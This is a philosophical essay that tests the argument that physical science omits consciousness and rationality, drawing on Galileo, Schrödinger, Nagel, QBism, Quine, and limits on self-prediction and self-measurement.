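# Whether physical science leaves out consciousness and reason, and whether only the first-person standpoint can detect them

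## The argument in seven steps, and the terms it uses

Brain scanners show where blood flow rises and falls, and electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical activity, but neither seems to show a pain or a thought. If a person with toothache checks whether 91 is a prime number while in a scanner, the scanner will record plenty of brain activity, but no part of the recording seems to be the pain or the calculation. The person knows about both without any equipment. Better machines might close this gap, or physical science might leave minds out by its nature, as some philosophers and physicists have argued.

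The puzzle is much older than the scanner. In the early eighteenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, sense and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it like a windmill. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Philosophy of Mind*, he wrote that the visitor would find "only parts pushing one another" and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz was writing about explanation, while the scanner raises a question about detection, but the two worries have been linked ever since.

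In *Why Science Hasn't Solved Consciousness (Yet)*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank argues that nobody could do science without having experiences, yet the founders of the scientific method set out to keep only what stays the same from one person's experience to the next. This left experience itself, largely by design, in what Frank calls science's blind spot. Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum theory, had earlier called this procedure objectivation. In *The Principle of Objectivation*, he insisted that he was describing how science works, not recommending that it work this way.

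Put together, these thoughts yield an argument that can go by the name of the omission argument:

1. Physical theories are products of conscious, reasoning minds.
2. People make these theories by leaving the maker out of the description.
3. So conscious reasoning is not among the things the theories describe.
4. Physical instruments register only what physical theories describe.
5. So no physical instrument can register consciousness or reasoning.
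6. Each of us nonetheless detects both in our own case.
7. So they are detectable only from the first-person standpoint.

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 are premises, and the word "so" marks what supposedly follows from them. Step 7 also depends on the unstated assumption that instruments and a subject's own access are the only ways to detect anything. But people ordinarily think they can see that a friend is in pain by looking at the friend's face, without an instrument. A defender of the argument would presumably answer that eyes count as instruments for this purpose.

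The contemporary philosopher David Chalmers comes close to step 5. In *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1998) observes that there is no "consciousness meter" to point at people, and that there seem to be "principled reasons why we can't have one". But he denies only that anyone can measure consciousness directly. Researchers still study it by taking what people say and do as a sign of what they experience. Step 5 is a good deal stronger, because it rules out registering consciousness at all.

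### Consciousness, reason and the two standpoints

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smelling a rose, and contrasts conscious creatures with tables and trees, since there is nothing it is like to be either. Doctors, however, often use the word to mean wakefulness. Philosophers also speak of access consciousness, which Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, explain as a state's capacity to play a part in reasoning, language and the voluntary control of action.

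Rationality is the capacity to believe and act for reasons, and so to reason correctly or incorrectly. Someone who sees a wet pavement and concludes that it has rained has a reason for the belief, though it may be a poor one if a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by. A barometer's reading tends to fall before rain, but the barometer draws no conclusion, so if its needle sticks, it is broken rather than unreasonable.

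The first-person standpoint is the access a subject has to their own experience and thinking by being that subject. The third-person standpoint is the access any suitably placed observer has. Chalmers (2004), in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, illustrates the difference with a person listening to music. Observers can study the sound, its effects on the ear and the auditory cortex, and what the listener does and says. Only the listener has direct access to the experience of hearing the music, with its distinctive quality. Chalmers counts both the observable facts and the experience as data that a science of consciousness has to explain.

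Consciousness and rationality need to be judged separately, which is easy to miss because step 3 is about conscious reasoning, while step 5 is about consciousness *or* reasoning. If physical theories fail to describe conscious reasoning, they might be missing only the consciousness. A black-and-white camera records a red square but not its color, and an instrument might likewise detect reasoning but not what thinking feels like. Or a science might account for feelings but not for the difference between a good inference and a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) makes a similar point, that an argument about pains and tastes may not apply to beliefs and desires.

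How far apart the two are is disputed. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block takes phenomenal properties to be distinct from any cognitive property, and admits that this is the controversial part of his view. Some of the evidence comes from an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960, which Sergent and de Vignemont describe. Participants briefly saw three rows of four letters. When asked afterward to report whatever they could, they managed about four letters on average. But when a tone sounded after the letters had disappeared, with its pitch indicating one of the rows, they could report the letters in that row, whichever it was. The result fits two readings. The participants may have experienced the whole array but been able to pass only part of it on to speech and reasoning, or the tone may have influenced what they consciously saw, even though it came after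 the letters.

### Physicalism, identity and cause

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical, or at least that the physical facts fix everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) borrows an illustration from the philosopher David Lewis. An image on a dot-matrix grid may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point, so two images with the same dots cannot differ in their symmetry. For the physicalist, the physical features of the world are the dots, and mental life is a pattern in them. More exactly, physicalism is true of our world if and only if any possible world that duplicates ours physically duplicates it in every respect. If physicalism is true, then, a perfect physical copy of the universe would have to include the toothache of the person in the scanner.

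Most physicalists accept that their view implies this much, but many doubt that the formula is enough to define physicalism. A dualist, who thinks mind and body differ in nature, could also agree that the same physical facts must always bring the same mental facts.

The identity theory goes further and holds that conscious states are brain states. U. T. Place, who helped to launch the theory in the 1950s, compared consciousness with lightning. People recognise lightning by looking, and they learn through theory and experiment that the same thing is a motion of electric charges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* gives another example, a professor of anatomy who is also dean of the medical school. A visitor may know that the professor hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does. If the theory is right, a scanner that detects the relevant brain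 process has detected the toothache, whether or not anyone looking at the screen realises it, and step 5 is false as it stands.

Many physicalists say that the mental depends on the physical, but not that the two are identical. A common reason, according to the entry on physicalism in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that creatures with very different biology might share the same psychological state, so no one type of brain state could be identical to that state.

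Causal closure is the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. When someone winces, the muscles contract because nerve impulses reach them, and those impulses come from other neurons or from the sense organs. If closure holds, tracing such a chain backwards will never reveal a gap that only something non-physical could fill. Descartes, by contrast, proposed that the immaterial mind could slightly change the shape of the pineal gland, a structure in the brain. *Causal closure principles and emergentism* cites one of several versions of closure, the philosopher David Papineau's "All physical effects have sufficient physical causes", and argues that even the strongest plausible version leaves room for some kinds of dualism.

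Physicalists often argue from closure that beliefs, desires and perceptions are physical, because they cause human behaviour and human behaviour has physical causes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts this argument among the main reasons for physicalism's dominance in philosophy since the 1960s. As stated, the argument has a gap, since a wince might have two sufficient causes, one physical and one mental. Most physicalists find that extravagant, because a sufficient physical cause would make a separate mental one unnecessary.

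Someone who accepts closure but denies that experiences are physical may end up with epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause conscious states but are never caused by them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* gives the example of a sharp pain that seems to make us wince. On this view, the neural process that produces the pain also causes the wince. T. H. Huxley, who held the view in the 1870s, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work.

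### Three ways of leaving the mind out

"Leaving out" can mean three things, and the difference matters for the whole argument. Exclusion from method means that scientists do not use or mention the knower's experience when they describe things. Exclusion from content means that no description physical science could ever give would be a description of the mind. Exclusion from the physical world means that the mind itself is not anything physical.

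Frank's history of the thermometer is a clear case of exclusion from method. People began with the bodily feeling of hot and cold. Investigators matched this feeling to the level of alcohol or mercury in a graduated tube, then used the degrees on the tube to study other things, such as the boiling point of water. A mathematical theory of heat and temperature followed, and later an account of heat as the random motion of atoms. By then the description no longer included anyone's feeling of warmth. Frank thinks scientists then mistakenly treated the abstractions as more real than the experience they started from.

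This leaves open whether any physical description could be a description of feeling cold. A physiologist can take the same thermometer, cool a volunteer's hand by ten degrees, and trace what happens in the skin, the nerves and the brain. The investigators who built the temperature scale set their own sensations aside, but that does not settle whether the process in the volunteer's brain is the sensation of cold. An identity theorist will say that it is, and that the physiologist has described the sensation without using the word. The sensation's absence from the theory of heat also does not show that it is non-physical, because the theory leaves out the investigators' hands too, and they are physical.

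So the move from step 2 to step 3 needs a further argument. Step 2 describes a method, while step 3 makes a claim about content, and that claim has to cover every possible physical theory, not just present ones, because step 5 says what no instrument *can* do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* presents a familiar argument of this kind. The usual methods of science explain what a thing does, how it changes and how its parts fit together, and after all of that one can still ask why the thing is conscious. If that question would remain after any physical explanation, that is some support for exclusion from content. Exclusion from the physical world would need another argument, because physicalism is a view about what exists, not about how people should study it or what their descriptions convey.

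In psychology, researchers have reversed an exclusion from method. According to Sergent and de Vignemont, the behaviourists of the early twentieth century dropped consciousness from their subject and studied only observable behaviour and its relation to outside stimuli. Later in the century consciousness became a respectable topic again. Whether that counts against exclusion from content depends on whether researchers now study experiences themselves. Many work with people's reports of their experiences, which anyone can record and analyse, and a defender of the omission argument can say that the experiences are still missing.

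### The strain between steps 5 and 6

When the patient in the scanner says "my tooth hurts", the words are vibrations in the air that any microphone can pick up. Gamez (2014), in *The measurement of consciousness*, points out that consciousness is supposed to cause such reports, so it would seem to be able to bring about physical changes. If the toothache helped to produce the words, then the microphone has recorded one of its effects, just as thermometers and seismographs work by recording effects, and step 5 looks too strong. If the toothache did nothing to produce the words, it seems that the patient would have said exactly the same without it, and it is hard to see how the remark expresses anything the patient has detected. Epiphenomenalists and physicalists have different replies to this, and each reply has drawbacks.

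## How physical science came to leave the observer out of its picture

Step 2 of the omission argument, that people make physical theories by leaving themselves out, is partly a claim about history. Most versions of that history begin in 1623, when Galileo described the universe as a book "written in the language of mathematics" in *The Assayer*, a polemic about comets. Later in the same work, he examined the claim that motion causes heat, which led him to ask which of the properties people perceive really belong to the things around them.

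### Galileo and the tickling hand

Galileo could not conceive of a body without some shape, size and place, but he could easily conceive of one without colour, taste, sound or smell. He concluded that in the object itself these are "mere names", and that they would disappear if living creatures did. He imagined moving his hand over a marble statue, then over a living man. The hand does the same thing both times, but the man feels a tickle when it reaches the soles of his feet. Galileo thought it would be silly to say that the hand has a power of tickling in addition to its power to move and touch, and that colours and tastes might no more belong to objects than the tickle belongs to the hand.

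Aristotle had taught the opposite. *Galileo's Visions* (Piccolino and Wade, 2014) explains that he took colour, taste and sound to be qualities of external things, which existed whether or not anyone perceived them. But Galileo's view also had ancient precedents. In *QBism and the Greeks*, the physicists Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack (2014) quote a fragment by the Greek atomist Democritus in which the intellect says that sweetness and colour exist only by convention, and that in truth there are only atoms and the void. The senses answer that the intellect is trying to overthrow them with evidence it got from them.

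Leaving the observer out made physics much easier to do. Galileo held that a musical note, apart from any listener, is a trembling of the air, and that the waves come more frequently in high notes than in low ones. Even a deaf person could count the waves, and the count can go into an equation. He explained heat by the number and speed of tiny fire particles. Physicists gave up those particles long ago, but they still describe pitch by frequency and heat by the motion of atoms.

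Galileo's results are sounder than the test he used to reach them. People can imagine a body without colour, but they can also imagine one without electric charge, yet physicists ascribe charge to matter because their theories need it. The better reason for not ascribing colour to an apple is that a theory of light and eyes can explain why the apple looks red without doing so.

It is also unclear where Galileo put the qualities he removed. In Stillman Drake's English translation they are in "consciousness", whereas *Two Kinds Of Properties* translates his Italian, *corpo sensitivo*, as "sensitive body". If he meant the body, he moved colour from one part of nature to another, where a physiologist could look for it. Piccolino and Wade read him roughly this way, as saying that external things produce sensory qualities by acting on a living creature's sense organs. Galileo also does not take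 reasoning out of nature in this passage. He uses reason to decide which properties belong to matter, but does not ask where reason itself belongs. He therefore offers some support for the claim that physicists left out sensory experience, but very little for the claim that they left out rationality.

### Schrödinger's onlooker

Schrödinger thought that scientists had removed the knower from their picture of nature, as well as colours and tastes. The chapter on objectivation in his *Mind and Matter* (1958) describes how people simplify nature, which is otherwise too complicated to deal with, by leaving out the "Subject of Cognizance", the one who does the knowing. They do this without noticing, and each of them steps back "into the part of an onlooker who does not belong to the world".

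According to Schrödinger, bodies make this step hard to see. A physicist's picture of the world includes the physicist's own body, so nobody seems to be missing from it. It also includes other people's bodies. The physicist has good reason to think that a colleague is conscious, but has no direct access to the colleague's consciousness, and so comes to treat it as part of the objective world. Since the two of them don't differ in any relevant way, the physicist concludes that his or her own mind must be part of that world too. The physicist has then put a mind back into the world as one of its contents, although on Schrödinger's view that same mind had constructed the world out of its sensations and memories.

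Schrödinger traces two contradictions, or "antinomies", to this procedure. One is people's astonishment at finding the scientific world "colourless, cold, mute". He finds its lack of colour and warmth unsurprising, because these are sensations and scientists had left the person who has them out of their model. The other is the vain search for the place where mind acts on matter. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had made that search in *Man on his Nature* (1940) and concluded that mind by itself cannot move a finger. Schrödinger argues that Sherrington was looking for the interaction in a picture of the world that already left out mind. Yet people feel responsible for what they do, and others praise or punish them for it. Schrödinger thought that the science of his day could not resolve this conflict.

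Schrödinger said that the mind could build the objective world only by excluding itself, so this world "does not contain its creator". He gave the example of a physiologist who traces what happens inside someone saying goodbye to a loved one they won't see for a long time. Signals travel along nerves from the brain to the arm, which waves, and to the glands that produce tears. But "however far physiology advances", he said, the physiologist will never come across the person's grief.

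A description of the world that leaves out colour is hardly a contradiction, any more than an architect's drawing of a kitchen that leaves out its smell. The search for the point where mind meets matter is harder to dismiss, but Schrödinger's diagnosis of it relies on his view that the material world is a construct of the mind. Someone who thinks the world existed before anyone described it can agree that physicists left themselves out of the description and still want to know how a decision moves an arm. The forecast about physiology does not follow from the method of leaving out the observer, because if the identity theory is true, the grief is among the signals that the physiologist traced.

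Schrödinger meant only to describe science, and he did not think it had to keep leaving out the observer. The psychologist Carl Jung had blamed Western science for neglecting the soul, and Schrödinger agreed that it did. But he warned that it was dangerous to withdraw quickly from a position held for over two thousand years, and that "we may lose everything" in return for more freedom in one special domain. He thought science would have to be "made anew", but did not claim to know how.

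### The view from nowhere

The philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1986 book *The View from Nowhere* gave this way of seeing things its best-known name. He had already described how people arrive at it in a 1979 lecture, *The Limits of Objectivity*. In his account, people first notice that things cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. They then notice that the same things also act on other objects and can exist unperceived, so the things need not resemble how they look or feel. Finally, they try to describe the things in terms that depend on no particular kind of perceiver. Nagel says creatures with quite different senses could share the resulting physics, provided they were rational and numerate. The procedure therefore removes the dependence on particular senses but still relies on reason, which Nagel later defended at length.

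The resulting physical description leaves out the points of view from which people started. Nagel still thinks minds can be understood objectively, though he expects that understanding to remain incomplete, and he regards the objectivity of physics as only one kind. Anyone who grasps that other people have experiences has already begun to think of their own point of view as one among many, and can know that an experience took place without being the person who had it. In *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Bernard Williams stressed that objectivity, for Nagel, is a style of understanding and does not divide things into two sorts. It is therefore awkward to cite Nagel in support of step 7, since he holds that one person can know about another's experience.

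By 2012 Nagel was putting the historical claim more strongly. In *Mind and Cosmos*, he wrote that the great advances in physics and biology became possible by "excluding the mind from the physical world" (quoted in *Bringing Mind to Matter*, The New Atlantis). In a longer excerpt in The Marginalian (2012), he adds that this allowed people to understand the world quantitatively, through timeless mathematical laws. The history shows only that investigators kept minds out of their descriptions of the physical world, though his phrase, taken literally, means that they excluded minds from the world itself.

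In *Galileo's Error* (2019), the philosopher Philip Goff similarly argues that Galileo could make physics mathematical only by first taking the sensory qualities out of matter. He concludes that people who are sure physics will explain consciousness because it has explained so much else misunderstand why it succeeded. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on the track record alone, but it does not show that physics will fail to explain consciousness. Galileo's physics had no account of digestion either, and physiologists have since explained much of it in physical and chemical terms. Goff could answer that nobody had to set digestion aside on purpose to get physics started.

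### The blind spot

Adam Frank developed his idea of a blind spot in science with the physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson. *The blind spot* breaks scientific method into five steps. Scientists set aside the aspects of experience on which people cannot always agree, such as how things taste. They construct abstract mathematical models, and they isolate and control things they can perceive. They use the models and these interventions to calculate future events, and finally they check the predictions against what they perceive. The blind spot appears when people forget that they needed experience throughout, and take the models for reality as it is apart from any observer.

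Frank and colleagues credit much of this to Edmund Husserl, the German philosopher who founded phenomenology. Phenomenologists try to describe the structures of lived experience from the first-person standpoint, and regard such experience as the foundation of all knowledge. Husserl held that science grows out of the "life-world", the world as people live in it before they theorise about it. He thought it absurd to think scientists could step outside this world, and blamed the spiritual crisis of modern scientific culture on forgetting it.

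It is hard to deny that scientists have experiences at every stage of their work, but how they find things out need not limit what they find. Galileo needed a telescope to discover the moons of Jupiter, but the moons do not depend on telescopes. Frank and colleagues would reply that no test compares a model with nature outside all human ways of seeing and acting. That would count equally against every scientific description, whether of moons or of minds, so it gives no special reason to think that minds are missing from science.

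### Measuring sensations

A historian could object that scientists did not leave experience out for long. In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber studied how much heavier a weight has to become before a person notices. Suppose someone holding 100 grams can just tell when the experimenter adds 2. Weber found that the smallest noticeable increase is a constant fraction of the starting weight, here one fiftieth, so the same person holding 200 grams will need another 4 to notice a difference. The rule holds only roughly and breaks down for very weak stimuli, but it works for several senses.

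Gustav Fechner, who had trained in medicine and taught physics, built a science on this rule and named it psychophysics in 1860. He treated each just noticeable step as one unit of sensation. In the example, each step multiplies the weight by 1.02, so it takes about 35 steps to go from 100 grams to 200, and another 35 to go from 200 to 400. On this scale, the feeling of heaviness grows by the same amount every time the weight doubles. Fechner's general formula is S = k log(I/I₀), where S is the strength of the sensation, I the strength of the stimulus, I₀ the weakest stimulus the person can detect, and k a constant.

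Fechner's equation, with a sensation on one side and a physical quantity on the other, came less than forty years after Weber's first experiments. A defender of step 2 can point out that Fechner's data were people's judgements about which weight was heavier, and that he assumed every just-noticeable step feels equally large, which he could not use a balance to check. The defender can also point out that research on sensation lagged about two centuries behind physics. Piccolino and Wade think this was partly because people considered only properties such as shape and motion fit subjects for science.

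Both replies seem right, but they leave step 2 as a claim about physics only. Physicists kept the observer's sensations out of their descriptions, and other scientists then used physical measurements to study those sensations. Schrödinger partly conceded this when he wrote that psychology "imperatively demands living-space". Fechner's formula may still leave out what heaviness feels like, but defenders of the omission argument would have to show that separately, because the history of physics does not establish it.

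### Carnap, Schrödinger and the man who was pinched

Fechner also assumed that the people lifting the weights felt something. In 1935 Schrödinger argued that all of science rests on an assumption of this kind, and that no scientist can test it. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, disagreed in print the following year. Bitbol (1998) reconstructs the dispute in *L'alter-ego et les sciences de la nature*.

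Schrödinger began with the fact that no scientist can repeat every experiment. Physicists rely on colleagues' written accounts and use them as if they had made the observations themselves. To do so, they have to suppose that their colleagues have perceptions like their own. Schrödinger called this hypothesis P, for "personality". He thought that observation could never confirm it, because an observer can always attribute another person's behaviour to the automatic workings of the nervous system. If you pinch a man and he cries out, perhaps that is how this automaton reacts to a pinch. A physiologist who explained the cry by saying that the man felt pain would be ignoring the real scientific problem, which is to trace the process from skin to throat. Schrödinger concluded that scientists must not use hypothesis P in scientific explanations, even though science depends on it.

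Carnap replied that people can test hypothesis P the way physicists test for an electric current. A physicist works out the current's strength from how much it heats the wire or how far it deflects a magnetised needle, and does not doubt the current merely because nobody can feel it from inside the wire. A psychologist may likewise infer a man's pain from his behaviour, given laws that connect feelings with behaviour. Carnap allowed that a stronger version of the hypothesis, on which no such laws could ever be found, would be untestable, but he denied that scientists need it.

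If Carnap was right, a cry can register pain as a needle registers a current, and step 5 of the omission argument fails. Bitbol criticises both Schrödinger and Carnap. In his view, Schrödinger invited the demand that he test his assumption when he called it a hypothesis, and Carnap overlooked that the same behaviour also fits a purely physiological explanation. Bitbol suggests that scientists rely on something more basic than either man's hypothesis, the practice of talking to one another as if each could take the other's place. That may well describe what happens in a laboratory, but it does not settle whether the pinched man is in pain. Carnap's answer to that question needs laws connecting feelings with behaviour, which somebody would first have to establish.

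### QBism and the return of the scientist

Some physicists think that quantum mechanics brings the observer back into physics. One such proposal is QBism, originally short for Quantum Bayesianism. Physicists use a mathematical object called a quantum state to calculate the chances of different measurement results. Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, treat this state as one person's degrees of belief about what that person will experience when acting on a system. They also treat the result of a measurement as a personal experience, and the measuring device as an extension of the person, like a prosthetic hand.

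On this view the theory is a standard for how a person's bets should fit together. Suppose a physicist can measure a particle's spin in any direction, with a result of +1 or −1, and expects an average of 0 along the x and y axes and 0.6 along the z axis. The Born rule, which links quantum states to probabilities, then fixes what the physicist should expect in every other direction. For a direction tilted 60 degrees from the z axis, the average must be 0.6 × cos 60°, or 0.3, which means a 65 per cent chance of getting +1. A physicist who finds that figure absurd may change the other expectations, but should not keep a set that breaks the rule. Fuchs and Stacey consider this standard objective, although the beliefs it governs are personal.

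Fuchs and Schack present QBism as a way to undo the exclusion that Schrödinger described. Quantum mechanics can describe a particle as being in a combination of several states, yet anyone who measures it experiences a single result. Fuchs and Schack think this puzzle, known as the measurement problem, arises because physicists take the quantum state to belong to a world without a subject, and then try to connect that world to somebody's experience. QBists start from the experience, so they don't need to make that connection. *An Introduction to QBism* (2013), by Fuchs, David Mermin and Schack, claims Schrödinger as a forerunner, based on a 1931 letter in which he wrote that the statements of quantum mechanics concern only the relation between object and subject. *Quantum Mechanics and Experience* (2014) objects that he was only rejecting an objectivist view of science.

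QBists bring the scientist back into physics only as the user of quantum mechanics. According to *QBism Is Not So Simply Dismissed* (2020), a person can use the theory to model everything except her direct awareness of her own experience. *French on London and Bauer, and QBism* (2025) notes that QBists also do not let observers assign a quantum state to themselves. QBism thus reverses the methodological exclusion of the knower by mentioning her experience at the outset, but it offers no new description of that experience.

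QBism also does little to show that other minds exist. Critics accuse QBists of solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. *Mutual Recognition in the Philosophy of Physics* (2026) replies that QBism rules out solipsism by definition, because it defines a measurement as an action on the world outside the agent. But a world outside the agent might contain no other minds, so QBists who trust a colleague's notebook seem to need something like hypothesis P as well.

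Nagel had doubted in 1979 that quantum theory could help here. He argued that even if physicists cannot describe the phenomena without an observer, that observer need not be a creature to whom things look and feel a particular way. At the end of his chapter on objectivation, Schrödinger questioned the claim of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg that observers unavoidably disturb what they observe, so that the boundary between subject and object has broken down. He accepted that the measuring device disturbs the object. But a device is a physical thing, and the subject, "if anything, is the thing that senses and thinks", so he would not call this an influence of the subject. He did want philosophers to give up the division between subject and object, but not because of any discovery in physics. He wrote that recent experiments could not have broken the barrier down because "this barrier does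 not exist".

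## Can a theory describe the mind that made it?

Schrödinger thought that physicists left themselves out of their descriptions of nature. Even if he was right, someone else's description might include them, just as a photographer missing from her own photographs can appear in someone else's. Step 3 of the omission argument, that physical theories do not describe conscious reasoning, therefore needs a reason why a theory must leave out its makers. Some philosophers have looked for that reason in the nature of observation.

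### The eye and its visual field

In his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined writing a book called *The World as I Found It*. The book would describe his body and list which parts moved when he willed them to, but it could not mention the self that found the world. He compared this self to an eye, which does not appear in its own visual field and, he thought, cannot be inferred from anything in it. He concluded that the self is a limit of the world rather than a thing in it.

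Roughly the same thought applies to science. A neuroscientist who wants to observe herself observing might lie in a scanner and watch images of her own brain on a screen. But she is still the one observing the images, and a second scanner would only give her more images to observe. On this view, no observation ever captures the observer, and because scientists test their theories by observation, their theories leave out the observer too.

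The example shows at most that an act of observing is not among the things it observes. The neuroscientist can play back the recording later and study what her brain was doing while she watched the screen, and a colleague could have studied it at the time. Wittgenstein's claim about the visual field was also too hasty. Nearby things take up more of the field than distant ones, so a person could work out roughly where the eye must be, as an investigator can work out from a photograph where the camera stood. He would presumably have replied that this locates an eyeball, which is not what he meant by the subject.

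The philosopher Angus Menuge makes a more down-to-earth case in *Science Needs a Mind to Work*. Like Frank and colleagues, he starts from the fact that scientists depend on conscious experience throughout their work. He infers that nobody is entitled to treat physics as secure and minds as doubtful. He adds that a scientist who claims to have confirmed a prediction has to be the same person who made it. For example, François Englert and Peter Higgs received the Nobel Prize in 2013 for a prediction they had made almost fifty years earlier, although the matter in their bodies had been changing all that time. Neuroscientists would also have no reason to look for the brain activity that goes with pain if people did not already know from introspection that pain exists.

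This is a good argument against anyone who thinks science has shown that there are no minds. But step 3 does not follow from Menuge's premises. If science needs minds, minds exist, and an identity theorist would agree and add that they are brains. Like Englert and Higgs, an oak replaces much of its matter over fifty years, and botanists can still describe it as one tree. A physicalist can say that people persist in a similar way, though philosophers dispute whether that kind of continuity is enough to make someone the same person over time.

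### Hearts, grammars and other people

A theory can describe something its author depends on to state it. In 1628 the English physician William Harvey published his account of how blood circulates. He could not have written it if his own blood had not been circulating, yet the account is true of him. Grammar books are an even closer parallel, because their authors follow the rules as they state them. For example, the verb in "A verb agrees with its subject" agrees with its subject.

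Theories are also general. Newton's law of gravitation does not mention him, but physicists could use it to calculate his weight. A correct theory of how people reason would cover the psychologists who reasoned their way to it, even if they had never studied one another. A defender of step 3 may object that a mind does the describing, whereas Harvey's heart only kept him alive. That may make a theory of minds harder to find, but it is no reason to think nobody could have one.

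The American philosopher W. V. Quine built his view of knowledge around this kind of circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he denied that philosophers have a standpoint of their own from which to set standards for science. He thought epistemologists, who study knowledge, have to reflect on science from within science, and he called their subject "a chapter of psychology". Psychologists study how people get from the light and sound reaching their sense organs to a description of a three-dimensional world. But psychologists built their own science from the same sort of input, so psychology is also a product of the process they study.

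Quine called this "reciprocal containment", because the study of knowledge is part of science and science is part of what that study examines. He wanted to understand how people manage to do science, and he saw no reason not to use what they had already learned. The circle would have been a serious fault if he had been trying to prove the truth of science from sensations alone, because he would have been assuming his conclusion, but he had given up on that project.

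So people can presuppose something when they do science and also explain it scientifically. Quine made this easier for himself by taking the stimulation of the sense organs as the input, and he did not much care where consciousness came in. A defender of the omission argument can object that Quine's psychologist explains how an organism produces theories without describing what it experiences. That may be right, but the psychologist would leave out just as much when studying someone who has never produced a theory of physics.

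One scientist can describe what another leaves out. The physicist John Realpe-Gómez (2020), in *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics*, points out that researchers on experience usually study people who are not scientists, and say that these people report "experiences" while the researchers report "observations". He gives the example of a person looking at an optical illusion while an experimenter with measuring equipment knows that it is one. If the experimenter hands over the equipment, the other person can find this out too. The two can therefore exchange the roles of observer and observed, so neither has to stay outside the description permanently. Realpe-Gómez then models a scientist as a physical system that a second scientist watches, and derives from this something like the equations of quantum mechanics. That derivation is speculative, but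 the exchange of roles does not depend on it.

### A box that defies forecasts

A defender of step 3 might also appeal to the limits on what anyone or anything can predict or record about a system to which it belongs. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that such limits would exist even in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the state of things at one time fix everything that happens later.

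Popper argued in part that a calculating machine can never finish an up-to-date description of itself. Writing the description changes the machine, so the description needs an addition, and writing the addition changes the machine again. The machine is like Laurence Sterne's Tristram Shandy, who spends a year writing his life story and gets no further than his first day. Popper also drew on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions about numbers undecided.

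Later philosophers found a simpler way to make the point. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Anyone can feed in a forecast of which light will flash, and the box then flashes the other one. Such a box would be easy to build. Even a very powerful computer with a complete wiring diagram could not forecast correctly if it had to feed its forecast into the box, because the box would flash the other light.

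A faster computer would do no better. But a second computer that did not reveal its forecast could calculate that the first was about to enter "green" and correctly predict red.

A forecast that affects its own subject can still come true. Suppose that publishing a forecast of *f* per cent turnout at an election makes the actual turnout 30 + *f*/2 per cent. A forecast of 50 would be wrong, since 55 per cent would vote, but a forecast of 60 would be right. The box is awkward because its designer made sure that no forecast could come true in this way.

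Izolda Takács concludes from the paradox that determinism contradicts itself. This seems mistaken, because the box is deterministic, and its wiring and the forecast together settle which light will flash. Ismael gives a better explanation of what goes wrong. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could predict everything because it knew the laws of nature and the state of every particle. Ismael replies that nothing inside the world could be in that position. Past events fix a future one only if nothing else interferes, and no part of the world can collect enough facts to be sure of that. Relativity provides an example, since no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second. If an explosion happens 200,000 kilometres away at noon, nobody here can detect it until two thirds of a second later.

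The physicist Donald MacKay thought a similar argument protected human freedom. In 1960 he argued in the journal *Mind* that a free choice is logically indeterminate until the person makes it. Suppose a neuroscientist has worked out from the state of your brain that you will order tea. If you believed this forecast, your brain would be in a different state from the one she studied, and the forecast might no longer hold. She could allow for that by writing a forecast that will come true if you believe it. But if you reject it, it may well be false, so you would not be making a mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that you are not bound to accept any forecast of your choice before you make it, although onlookers who kept their forecast from you would be right to believe it.

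MacKay noticed something odd about being told one's own future. But onlookers can also predict what the box will do, and none of them can give it a correct forecast. Hardly anyone would call the box free or conscious. The limit applies to anything that reacts to a forecast of its behaviour in a way that makes the forecast false.

### What a part can record about the whole

The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system changes by chance. For classical systems, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (features that can vary independently) than the whole system.

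For example, let switch A be the apparatus and switch B the object. Each is at 0 or 1, so the pair has four possible states, written with A's position first: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A's only record is its own position. That position is 0 in both 00 and 01, so A's record is the same for two different states of the pair.

A measurement solves the problem only if A's starting position is fixed. Suppose that A flips if B is at 1 and stays put if B is at 0. If A starts at 0, it ends up in the same position as B, so its position shows where B is. But requiring A to start at 0 rules out half of the original states. If A can start in either position, 00 stays as it is and 11 becomes 01, so A ends up at 0 in both cases even though B is at 0 in one and 1 in the other. Extra memory does not help, because the new switches have states of their own. An apparatus with ten switches has 1,024 possible states,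 but together with a single outside switch it has 2,048.

An outside apparatus with two switches of its own, both starting at 0, can distinguish all four states by copying the positions of A and B. It cannot distinguish all the states of the larger system that includes its own switches, but a third apparatus could. So for every observer, there is some system whose exact state that observer cannot determine. It doesn't follow that there is some system whose state *no* observer can determine, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that someone is everyone's mother.

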